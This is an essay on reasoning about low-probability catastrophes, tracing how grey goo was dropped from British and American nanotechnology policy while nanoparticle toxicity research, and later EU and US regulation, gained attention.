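In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) draws on risk management to argue that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to people who dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe to focus on AI's immediate risks.

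The principle rests on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain because missing one heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that when one mistake is far worse than the other, the two sides of a dispute should not carry the same burden of proof. For a possible catastrophe, the heavier burden falls on whoever wants to dismiss it.

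His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied its booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that rubber seals in the boosters could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

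The greater the loss a disaster would cause, the lower the probability needed to justify studying it. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *f* the chance that a study would lead people to prevent it, and *c* the cost of the study. The study is worth its cost if *p* × *f* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*f* × *L*).

According to Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner set *L* for human extinction at $600 trillion in the book. He counted 12 billion present and future people at a deliberately low $50,000 each. At that value, a $1 million study with a 1% chance of preventing extinction would pay for itself if the probability of the disaster were above about 1 in 6 million.

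One difficulty is that nobody has a reliable *p* for a new technology. Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers routinely work with rough expert judgements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators may be unable to give a single probability for a catastrophic terrorist attack, for instance, but might be able to say that it is above zero and below 5%.

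A harder objection is that any invented disaster would pass. King and colleagues imagine a new chemical that sets off a chain reaction destroying the ozone layer. The probability is arguably not zero, but banning chemistry because of it would be ridiculous. The philosopher Don Howard makes the same complaint about AI in *Apocalyptomania*, arguing that every innovation carries some tiny risk of a cataclysm nobody has yet imagined. Wiener adds that the number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as the required probability approaches zero. If extinction also counts as an infinite loss, setting priorities among them becomes almost impossible.

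Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people warning of the risk. He also points out that the probabilities claimed for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That may answer the worry for AI, but it doesn't solve the general problem.

The objection is much stronger against banning things than against studying them. A ban on chemistry would be enormously expensive, while a chemist could probably dismiss the ozone story in an afternoon. Still, investigating a million invented disasters at $1,000 each would cost a billion dollars.

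Invented disasters also tend to cancel out. If one person imagines, without evidence, that a new compound will destroy the ozone layer, another can imagine that it will save it from something worse, and neither gives a reason to act. Boisjoly's warning was different because he could point to a particular part and explain why cold weather would make it fail. A scenario therefore deserves serious study if it has a mechanism that competent people have tried and failed to rule out. A quick initial review will often show whether a scenario has such a mechanism.

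Another weakness of Price's principle is that it gives officials a reason to start investigating a scenario but no rule for when to stop. Price says the bar for setting aside AI catastrophe is "exceedingly high". If officials applied that standard to every extreme scenario, they could hardly ever drop one, even after an expert review like the Royal Society's, which set grey goo aside.

### Why people neglect credible catastrophes

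A risk can meet Price's standard and still get little attention. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) explains why by contrast with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, such as a forest or a fishery. That damage is usually gradual, and rising prices or falling catches give societies some chance to learn and adapt. A rare global catastrophe may give no such warning and may leave nobody to learn from it. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the resulting neglect the tragedy of the uncommons and describes three mechanisms behind it.

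People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody can remember a disaster that has never happened. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) similarly argues that people rely on emotional memories to judge danger and have no such memories of human extinction.

Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect called mass numbing. A child trapped in a well can hold a country's attention for days, but few people feel a million times worse about a million deaths than about one.

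Legal liability does too little to deter catastrophic risks. Courts normally discourage dangerous conduct by making those responsible pay, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Its shareholders therefore lose no more in a disaster that costs a thousand times the company's value than in one that bankrupts it. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no courts in which to sue.

The public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has seen, such as plane crashes. Wiener expects these mechanisms to reverse that pattern for rare catastrophes, so that experts worry more than the public. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as an example of the kind of disaster policymakers neglect because its probability is low or unknown.

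People can also pay too much attention to a risk. Kuran and Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which a fear spreads because people learn it from one another and some hide their doubts to fit in. Activists can start a cascade on purpose, and it may do good or harm. A vivid story may be enough to make a danger easy to imagine even if it has never happened, which could explain how grey goo reached the front pages in 2003. Wiener's mechanisms are therefore not enough to show that a particular extreme scenario got too little attention.

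Wiener thinks the best argument for acting in advance is that people cannot learn from a catastrophe of this kind by trial and error. He puts less weight on uncertainty, since many ordinary risks that societies learn to handle are also uncertain. But precautions can also go catastrophically wrong. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

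## How grey goo left the nanotechnology agenda, 2000 to 2006

Officials paid almost no attention to grey goo for more than a decade after Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler's example was a machine that could copy itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material. In a bottle of chemicals the material would run out quickly, so a catastrophe would require a machine that could also move about and feed on living matter.

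In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled fearing that the public would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, that it would ignore the dangers. He included the worst case to make readers think about both.

### How the scenario reached officials

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse them without rare materials or a large factory. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. By December 2003 his proposal was much milder. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to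 promote molecular manufacturing, reported at the time that Joy had told *Wired* that society should "give the good guys a head start".

The U.S. government was then spending heavily on nanotechnology through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that President Clinton had announced in 2000. The briefing for a House of Representatives hearing on 9 April 2003 still cited Joy's essay, by then three years old, as a reason some people advised caution. The witnesses included Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University in Texas who wanted research on whether nanoparticles were toxic. The committee therefore heard about both molecular manufacturing and nanoparticles, from people who did not see each other as rivals for its attention.

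In Britain the alarm came from Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, the ETC Group and Prince Charles. *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of escaped nanorobots, came out in November 2002. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, asked governments for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group also wrote about self-replicating machines, but it wanted the moratorium to stop products that factories were already making, arguing that nobody knew whether they were safe.

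The headlines about the Prince of Wales and grey goo followed in April. BBC News reported in *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'* (2003) that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had gone on the radio to play down the danger. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Corporate Watch (2004), a British campaign group, later claimed that Sainsbury had wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. Any such plan failed, and the claim is an opponent's guess about his motive.

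The Prince did not hold the view that the headlines suggested. In July 2004 he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe in the robots it describes, according to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004). He now raised the possibility of something like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Physics World called the resulting coverage an "extraordinary media fuss", but the comparison was much closer than grey goo to the worry about nanoparticles, because doctors had prescribed thalidomide before anyone had tested it properly.

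Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) called worry about the unknown effects of nanoparticles reasonable, but reported that scientists found the idea of a plague of nanorobots ridiculous. It also said that scientists themselves dreaded that the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected genetically modified crops. That risk gave anyone who depended on research money a reason to want grey goo out of the conversation, whether or not it was possible.

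### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

The grey goo scenario centred on the *assembler*, a programmed robot about the size of a bacterium that would build things by joining molecules. The most prominent critic of the assembler idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of 60 carbon atoms.

In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley first explained why assemblers would have to copy themselves. Thirty grams of a typical product contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to make that much. But if the assembler consisted of a billion atoms, it could build a copy of itself in one second. After 60 seconds of doubling there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or roughly 10¹⁸, and together they could make about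 50 kilograms of product every second. Assemblers seemed commercially useless unless they could copy themselves, but that ability also made them seem frightening.

Smalley then argued that nobody could build an assembler anyway, for two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** In a chemical reaction, an atom is not moved on its own. Its bonds depend on perhaps five to fifteen neighbouring atoms, all within about a nanometre. To control the reaction fully, an assembler would need a finger on each of these atoms. The fingers would themselves consist of atoms, and there isn't room for them all.
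- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms in a finger would form bonds with the atom they were carrying, so the assembler would often be unable to let go of it in the right place.

Drexler replied that assemblers would not have such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule by its far end and bring the reactive part to a chosen spot on the workpiece, where the ordinary forces between atoms would drive the reaction, as they do in any other. The machine would only have to control where the molecules met. Enzymes and ribosomes already make molecules without gripping every atom, so the objections could not rule out all machines of this kind.

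Drexler and Smalley's longest exchange was the cover story of *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what liquid it would work in. He argued that the enzymes biologists understand need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that he was proposing machinery that needed no solvent, in which conveyors and arms would bring molecules together. Smalley did not believe that a mechanical arm could direct reactions in this way, and accused Drexler of having "scared our children" with an imaginary monster.

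Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley had refuted a design that nobody was proposing. Smalley's question about water was harder to answer. Biology is good evidence that molecular machines can exist, but weaker evidence for machines that work dry and build with materials no cell uses. Drexler had published calculations for such machines in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), but had no working device. The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society that was sympathetic to Drexler, wrote in 2004 that the two men had been talking past each other and had settled nothing. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced that Smalley had failed, but its reviewer was its research director, Chris Phoenix, who was about to publish a paper with Drexler.

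That paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", appeared in June 2004 and removed much of the connection between molecular manufacturing and grey goo. The earlier answer to Smalley's 19 million years was a swarm of free-floating replicators. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed large numbers of simple robot arms, fixed inside a factory and working in parallel. One factory could make the parts for another, so capacity could still grow very fast, but no part of it could function in the wild because it would need purified raw materials and instructions from outside. An arm removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket", according to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

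According to the paper, a runaway replicator was physically possible, but designing one would take great effort and bring no commercial gain. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban building one. Phoenix considered it "far more serious" that a country with molecular factories could produce ordinary, non-replicating weapons in enormous numbers and start an arms race or a war. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from such questions.

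Drexler, who had invented the grey goo scenario, wanted officials to shift their attention from it to another extreme scenario. Critics of molecular manufacturing could quote the phrase about distraction and leave out what he thought grey goo distracted people from.

### What Congress asked for, and who changed it

The United States came close to officially settling whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In May 2003 the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) included a study of the technology. Reviewers were to examine its state, identify the main barriers and try to reach a consensus on feasibility. If it was feasible, they had to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research programme. A separate study would consider whether "safe nanotechnology" needed standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines.

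President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003, two days after the date of the Smalley exchange.

| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing" | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Detailed questions | Barriers, current research, timetable, research programme | None |
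| Subject of the safety study | "Safe nanotechnology" | "Responsible development" |
| Deadline for the safety study | Within six years | In the first three-yearly review |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | Listed | Listed |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Listed | Left out |

The new term, *self-assembly*, made the feasibility study almost pointless. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine placing them, because of their shapes and the forces between them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Chemists had been doing this for years, so it was already known to be possible. The trade newsletter *TNT Weekly* (2003) compared the study to investigating "the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a sharp knife".

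The newsletter *TNT Weekly* at first attributed this wording to ignorance, assuming that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the industry, disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003). A week earlier, Lovy had thought that supporters of molecular manufacturing had something to celebrate. Lovy now pointed to the earlier House version and concluded that people who understood nanotechnology had chosen the words for political reasons. *TNT Weekly* then checked with its own contacts and withdrew its theory.

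The best evidence about who was responsible concerns the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for companies making conventional nanotechnology products. According to The New Atlantis, an Alliance official told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed it. But he had also told *US News* that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", and that, knowing who would influence the study, he doubted it would look at molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute reposted these remarks in *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

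The legislative history fits this account. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Senate committee's bill set up two research centres where the House bill had the two studies. The compromise text was a substitute that the Senate received on 18 November. The Congressional Record (2003) lists its five sponsors as Senators McCain, Allen, Wyden, Stevens and Hollings. The change was therefore deliberate and the Alliance had asked for it, but this evidence does not show who wrote the new clause. Staff of another sponsor or of the White House could have written it.

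The motive is also open to dispute. Modzelewski said that there was no scientific interest in the subject. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, blamed a coalition of researchers who had taken over the word "nanotechnology" for unrelated work and feared public concern about its dangers. Both could be true, since a chemist who thought assemblers were nonsense would also have resented losing a grant over them. During the final debate, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas promised a move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Some legislators were apparently voting for the money because of self-replication, even though Congress had just decided not to examine whether it was feasible.

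The Act kept the other study. Under the U.S. Code, the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, had to assess whether responsible development needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies". The list of subjects began with self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments, followed by encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. *TNT Weekly* argued that it was absurd to consider the escape of self-replicating machines while refusing to ask whether anyone could build them. Perhaps the industry cared less about a list of topics for a future review than about a finding that might have tied its products to Drexler's, but that is only a guess.

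The best chance of a technical answer on grey goo had thus passed before Washington paid much attention to nanoparticles. The Act authorised about $3.68 billion over four years for five agencies, of which the Environmental Protection Agency's share was $24.8 million, or 0.7%. A surge in toxicology funding therefore does not explain why molecular manufacturing was dropped from the bill.

### Why toxicity research was also unwelcome

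Many nanotechnologists did not want to talk about nanoparticles either. The clearest record of this is an anthropological study that followed the work of Rice University's Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology from 2003 to 2008 and included interviews with the people involved. The National Science Foundation had funded the center in 2001, and Smalley was one of the scientists who helped create it. Its official purpose was to find uses for nanotechnology, such as membranes that filter polluted water and gold particles that help destroy tumours.

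Two of the centre's leaders, Colvin and the environmental engineer Mark Wiesner, began saying publicly that someone should find out whether the new materials were harmful. Wiesner reminded audiences of DDT and asbestos. Other nanotechnologists, funders and university administrators tried to stop them. Some tried to keep the two from being invited to meetings, and senior people at Rice met to discuss how to restrain them. Officials at the National Science Foundation objected that toxicology was a job for regulators and their agency did not pay for it.

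Part of the trouble was that people at the centre used the word "implications" in two senses. Toxicologists meant the risk that a particle would harm someone, while many chemists meant the risk that talk of harm would turn the public against nanotechnology and end its funding. In the second sense, a toxicity experiment was itself a risk. Colvin replied that refusing to do the research would produce a worse backlash later. She also pointed out that nobody was entitled to call the materials safe without data.

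Very little data existed on the implications of engineered nanoparticles. Between 2000 and 2004, the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent about 0.5% of its budget on studying them, and most of that went to Rice. Late in 2003, the Environmental Protection Agency moved its nanotechnology money into this research. By Colvin's account, she largely wrote the call for proposals, and about $5 million a year began to reach other laboratories.

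The first result to get wide publicity came from Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist at Southern Methodist University. She put largemouth bass in water containing buckyballs from Colvin's laboratory for 48 or 96 hours and found signs of damage in their brains and gills. Colvin withdrew her name from the paper. Oberdörster later said that Colvin had not expected to find toxicity and did not want the result to get out. Colvin said she withdrew because there were too few data and because the fish had been exposed to bare buckyballs, a form that companies seldom sold. Oberdörster published the paper in the spring of 2004, and the *New York Times* covered the story.

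Colvin's own paper followed in August. Her group tested several kinds of buckyball on human cells and found that attaching water-soluble chemical groups to the surface made them far less toxic. Materials chemists found this much more attractive than reports of dead or injured animals, because it made toxicity a property they could adjust and a problem they could build a career on. People at the centre began to speak of "safety by design".

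The Rice case is unusual, because few other nanotechnology centres took safety so seriously at the time. It is still evidence against the simple explanation that the industry promoted concern about nanoparticles to draw attention away from grey goo. At Rice, at least, researchers had to push for attention to nanoparticle safety against the same fear of losing funding that had worked against molecular manufacturing. The agency money that moved to toxicity research had previously paid for applications of nanotechnology, and no office lost staff who had been working on runaway replicators.

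### How the balance tipped in 2004

In May 2004 the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a report that strongly linked the risks of nanotubes and other nanoparticles to those of asbestos. Insurers had paid out enormous sums for asbestos, often on policies they had sold decades before anyone sued. Two scholars of technology who traced the debate later argued that the report changed it irreversibly. They said that people who wanted precautions had previously pictured the dangers as grey goo, but that after the report the health and environmental effects of particles became one of everyone's main concerns.

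The claim is plausible, but "irreversibly" overstates the effect of the report, which probably sped up a change already under way. Swiss Re was neither a campaign group nor a competitor for research grants, and if it was worried, companies might find their products hard to insure. But the ETC Group had asked for a halt to new nanomaterials sixteen months earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency had already redirected its funding, and newspapers had reported on the fish in March. The British study was also well advanced. At a workshop for it the previous autumn, some experts had called for more assessment of nanotubes, while many thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, as the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) recorded.

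The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their study on 29 July 2004, seven weeks after Phoenix and Drexler's paper. In Annex D, the working group asked whether grey goo was a distraction from more important issues. It saw no sign that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, so it directed regulators to "more pressing concerns". Drexler had also told the group that grey goo was not the problem to worry about.

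This was a reasonable judgement about accidents. The scenario's inventor, its critics and the working group all thought that nobody would make a runaway replicator by mistake. Many chemists thought assemblers could not work at all, while Drexler thought they could but that sensible engineers would build them in a safer form. They did not agree about the arms race that Phoenix and Drexler feared, because that risk depended on whether molecular factories were possible. Annex D was also an expert opinion, not an engineering study. The closest thing to an official engineering study was the proposed one that had been dropped from the American bill eight months earlier.

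On nanoparticles the working group was much more demanding. Its main recommendations were that:

- the government should fund a dedicated centre to study the toxicity of nanoparticles and nanotubes, how long they last in the environment and how people come into contact with them;
- factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, and keep them out of waste as far as possible;
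- nobody should release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks;
- regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, with its own tests;
- an independent scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies could put them in consumer products such as cosmetics, and the label should list them;
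- safety officials should review the limits on workers' exposure.

Much of this reversed the burden of proof, since companies were to treat nanotubes as dangerous until somebody showed otherwise. The group asked for no comparable precaution against self-replicating machines. That difference is defensible, since workers were already handling nanotubes and a mask or a filter cost little, while no self-replicating machines existed.

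The group also recommended a standing body, with members from many backgrounds, to spot problems with new technologies as early as possible, a practice known as horizon scanning. It wanted the government's chief scientific adviser to commission independent reviews after two years and again after five, covering both what officials had done and how the science had changed. Either review could have reconsidered molecular manufacturing. But the group named no *review trigger*, a sign stated in advance that would put a risk back on the agenda, such as a working arm that placed molecules reliably. Without one, the question would return only if someone on the panel thought to raise it.

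Sainsbury welcomed the report, promised a formal reply by the end of the year and said ministers had learned that debate about major technologies had to happen "upstream", before products reached the shops (The Register, 2004). Older stories listed beneath The Register's article included "World safe from nanobot 'grey goo'" and "Nanotech buckyballs kill fish". Corporate Watch was also pleased, and argued that the study had vindicated the groups that had warned about nanoparticles.

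### What became of the American duty

The National Research Council still had to carry out both studies in the Act. Its *Statement of Task* repeated the wording of the law in full, including its reference to self-replicating machines. The review, published in 2006, considered the feasibility of molecular manufacturing as well as self-assembly, which was a generous reading of the odd clause. According to the Foresight Institute, it found that chemists could already make simple things by self-assembly and called for experiments towards molecular manufacturing.

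The review's main advice on responsible development was to expand research into how nanomaterials affect health, safety and the environment. Colvin had been asking for this research, which had little to do with the first items on Congress's list. The Act required an assessment of whether standards were needed, so the Council could meet its duty without proposing any for machines that nobody knew how to build. The Act also required the study only once, and no agency had to return to the subject if the technology improved.

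The clause is still in the U.S. Code. Congress amended that section in 2017 to require the reviews every four years, but kept the reference to self-replicating machines.

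## What nanotechnology rules cover and what they leave out

By 2006, officials in Britain and the United States had decided that engineered nanoparticles were the part of nanotechnology that needed rules. Neither country passed a general nanotechnology safety law, nor did the European Union. Instead, regulators adjusted existing laws on chemicals, cosmetics, food and workplaces, and some changes did not take effect until 2020.

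### Why chemical law missed small particles

Chemical law mostly sets requirements by weight. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne of it a year, and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Weight thresholds work less well when particle sizes differ, because a solid particle reacts with living tissue at its surface, and small particles have far more surface per gram.

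A sphere of diameter *d* and density *ρ* has a surface area of π*d*² and a mass of *ρ*π*d*³/6, so its surface area per gram is 6/(*ρd*). Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, has a density of about 4 grams per cubic centimetre. A gram of particles 2 micrometres (0.0002 cm) across has a surface area of 6 / (4 × 0.0002) = 7,500 square centimetres, about the size of a small desktop. A gram of particles 20 nanometres across, 100 times smaller, has a surface area of 75 square metres, about the floor area of a flat, and contains a million times as many particles.

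A company that made 900 kilograms of the finer powder a year would not have to register it, although that amount would have as much surface area as 90 tonnes of the coarser powder.

The law also did not distinguish between particle sizes of the same substance, as Ann Dowling of the Royal Society had complained in 2004. A company could therefore rely on tests of coarse titanium dioxide powder to sell the fine form.

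Surface area is only a partial guide to toxicity. The buckyball experiments at Rice University showed that the chemical groups on a particle's surface could change its toxicity enormously, and the shape of carbon nanotubes also affects how toxic they are.

### What long nanotubes do to animals

In 2008 a team led by Craig Poland at the University of Edinburgh tested the comparison with asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. The team injected 50 micrograms of nanotubes into the abdomens of normal mice, where the lining is similar and easier to reach. The review *Mesothelioma* describes two long samples of nanotubes, one short sample and one tangled sample. Fibres longer than 15 micrometres made up 84% of the fibres in one long sample and 24% in the other. Other mice received long asbestos, short asbestos or carbon black, a powder without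 fibres.

After a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas (small lumps of immune cells) on the diaphragm, while the short ones had not. A 2018 review, *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, describes the damage as similar to or greater than that from long asbestos.

The likely mechanism is the same as for asbestos. Macrophages, the immune cells that clear foreign particles by swallowing them, cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, according to *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*. Their failed attempts prolong the inflammation. Long fibres also get stuck in the chest cavity because they cannot enter the pores that drain it.

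A week is too short for cancer to develop, and Poland's team did not follow the mice any longer. Other groups did look for mesothelioma, and their results are below. The last two rows come from *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma*, and the rest come from *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*.

| Experiment | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|
| 3 mg injected into the abdomens of mice missing one copy of a tumour-suppressing gene | Yes |
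| 0.24 mg injected into the scrotums of rats | Yes, after 40 weeks |
| 2 to 20 mg of very short nanotubes (under 1 micrometre) injected into the abdomens of rats | None after two years |
| Long nanotubes injected around the lungs of normal mice | In 10–25% of the mice, against 9% with asbestos |
| Nanotubes delivered into the lungs of rats through the windpipe | In 16% of the rats after 24 to 27 months |

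The first experiment is the weakest evidence, because the mice were prone to cancer and received 60 times the dose that Poland's team used. Injections also bypass the nose and airways, which keep many fibres out of the lungs. The windpipe experiment is closer to a worker's exposure, though it still differs from breathing in dust over many years.

The danger of a carbon nanotube depends on more than its length. *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* recounts earlier work in which nanotubes averaging only 4 to 5 micrometres caused mesothelioma in as many as 80 to 100% of the rats in a group. Thin, tangled nanotubes caused no mesothelioma, even in six rats that the researchers watched for up to three years. A regulator therefore cannot treat carbon nanotubes as one substance with one level of danger. In 2014 the International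 Agency for Research on Cancer classified one long, rigid type as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

Nobody has yet traced a case of mesothelioma in a person to nanotubes. That is only mildly reassuring, because the disease usually appears decades after asbestos exposure and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000.

### The main rules

| Rule | In effect | What it asks for | Main limit |
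|---|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics regulation | 2013 | The word "nano" beside each nanomaterial in the list of ingredients, and notice to the European Commission before sale | Covers only deliberately made materials that are insoluble or persist in the body |
| REACH changes of 2018 | 2020 | A description of each nanoscale form of a registered substance, with safety data that apply to it | Registration still starts at one tonne a year |
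| US reporting rule of 2017 | 2017 | A one-time report to the Environmental Protection Agency on each nanoscale form a company makes or processes | Asks for information the company already has, without new tests |
| US workplace limit for carbon nanotubes | 2013 | No more than 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift | A recommendation that employers may ignore |

The REACH changes come closest to what the Royal Society's working group wanted in 2004, when it asked regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance. A company can no longer rely on tests of a coarse powder without showing that they apply to the fine one. The American rule is much weaker. The Environmental Protection Agency learned from it what was on the market, which the agency needed to know before it could regulate anything, but the rule did not make companies find out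 whether their products were toxic. The agency had more power over carbon nanotubes because it had decided in 2008 that they could count as new chemicals rather than as a form of graphite.

Workplace limits show how much this distinction can matter. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends a limit for nanotubes of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. The binding American limit for fine synthetic graphite dust is 5 milligrams per cubic metre, so an employer who treated nanotubes as graphite could expose workers to 5,000 times as much. NIOSH set its limit at the lowest concentration it could measure reliably, and did not claim that this level was free of risk.

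The cosmetics rule became weaker in 2026. Companies had been required to notify the Commission six months before selling most products that contained nanomaterials, which gave it time to ask its scientific committee for an opinion. The Commission proposed dropping this notification as part of a package to cut costs for the chemical industry. In June, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states restored it but removed the six-month wait, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. The Council of the EU's *Chemicals* describes the same compromise as "preserving" the notification. Companies will still have to notify the Commission, but they will be able to start selling a product before the scientific committee has considered it.

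The Parliament approved the package on 22 October by 477 votes to 59 (Premium Beauty News, *EU*, 2026), and ministers backed it in November (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The loss is limited for sunscreens, because the EU must separately approve the nanomaterials that block ultraviolet light, along with colourants and preservatives.

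### Two verdicts on titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Food companies used it for decades to whiten sweets, icing and chewing gum. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority found that up to half the particles in the additive, by number, could be smaller than 100 nanometres. The authority could not rule out that the particles damaged DNA, so it could no longer call the additive safe. The European Commission withdrew approval in January 2022, and food companies had until August to stop using it.

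The dispute over inhaling titanium dioxide powder ended the other way. In 2016 a French safety agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee preferred the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. France and the Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against them on 1 August 2025, as it announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025).

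The case depended on the density of the dust in the study behind the classification, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling very fine titanium dioxide. If the dust had filled too much of their lungs, almost any powder might have had the same effect. To check this, the risk committee had to use the dust's density to convert its weight into a volume. Very fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump takes up more room than solid titanium dioxide of the same weight. The Court held that the committee had not considered everything relevant when it assessed the study.

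But the Court also said that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. The campaign group foodwatch called this contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, and pointed out that the Court's own Advocate General had supported the classification in February 2025. The two findings are compatible, though, because judges can see that experts left something out without knowing what the experts would have concluded if they had considered it.

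A food additive loses its approval when the authority can no longer confirm that it is safe, so the food decision did not establish that the additive had harmed anyone. A cancer classification needs evidence that the substance may cause cancer, and the judgment that this test was not met does not establish that the dust is safe. The classification also covered much more than nanotechnology, because it included particles of up to 10 micrometres, 100 times the usual upper limit for a nanoparticle.

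### Money for safety research

The U.S. government reports its nanotechnology safety spending under "responsible development", a heading that also includes ethical, legal and social questions. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
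|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |
| Responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| Share of the programme | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| NIOSH | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0 |

The 2024 share was almost five times the 0.5% that the programme spent on the implications of nanoparticles between 2000 and 2004, though the older figure covers a narrower category. The President's 2026 request would have cut responsible development by 71% from its 2024 level, about twice the 36% cut to the whole programme. It would also have ended nanotechnology funding at NIOSH, the institute that recommended the nanotube limit. Congress sets the final amounts.

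Congress has given the programme little long-term direction. The 2003 Act authorised funding only until 2008, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* reports that renewal bills introduced in three Congresses failed to become law. The programme continued to receive money through annual budgets.

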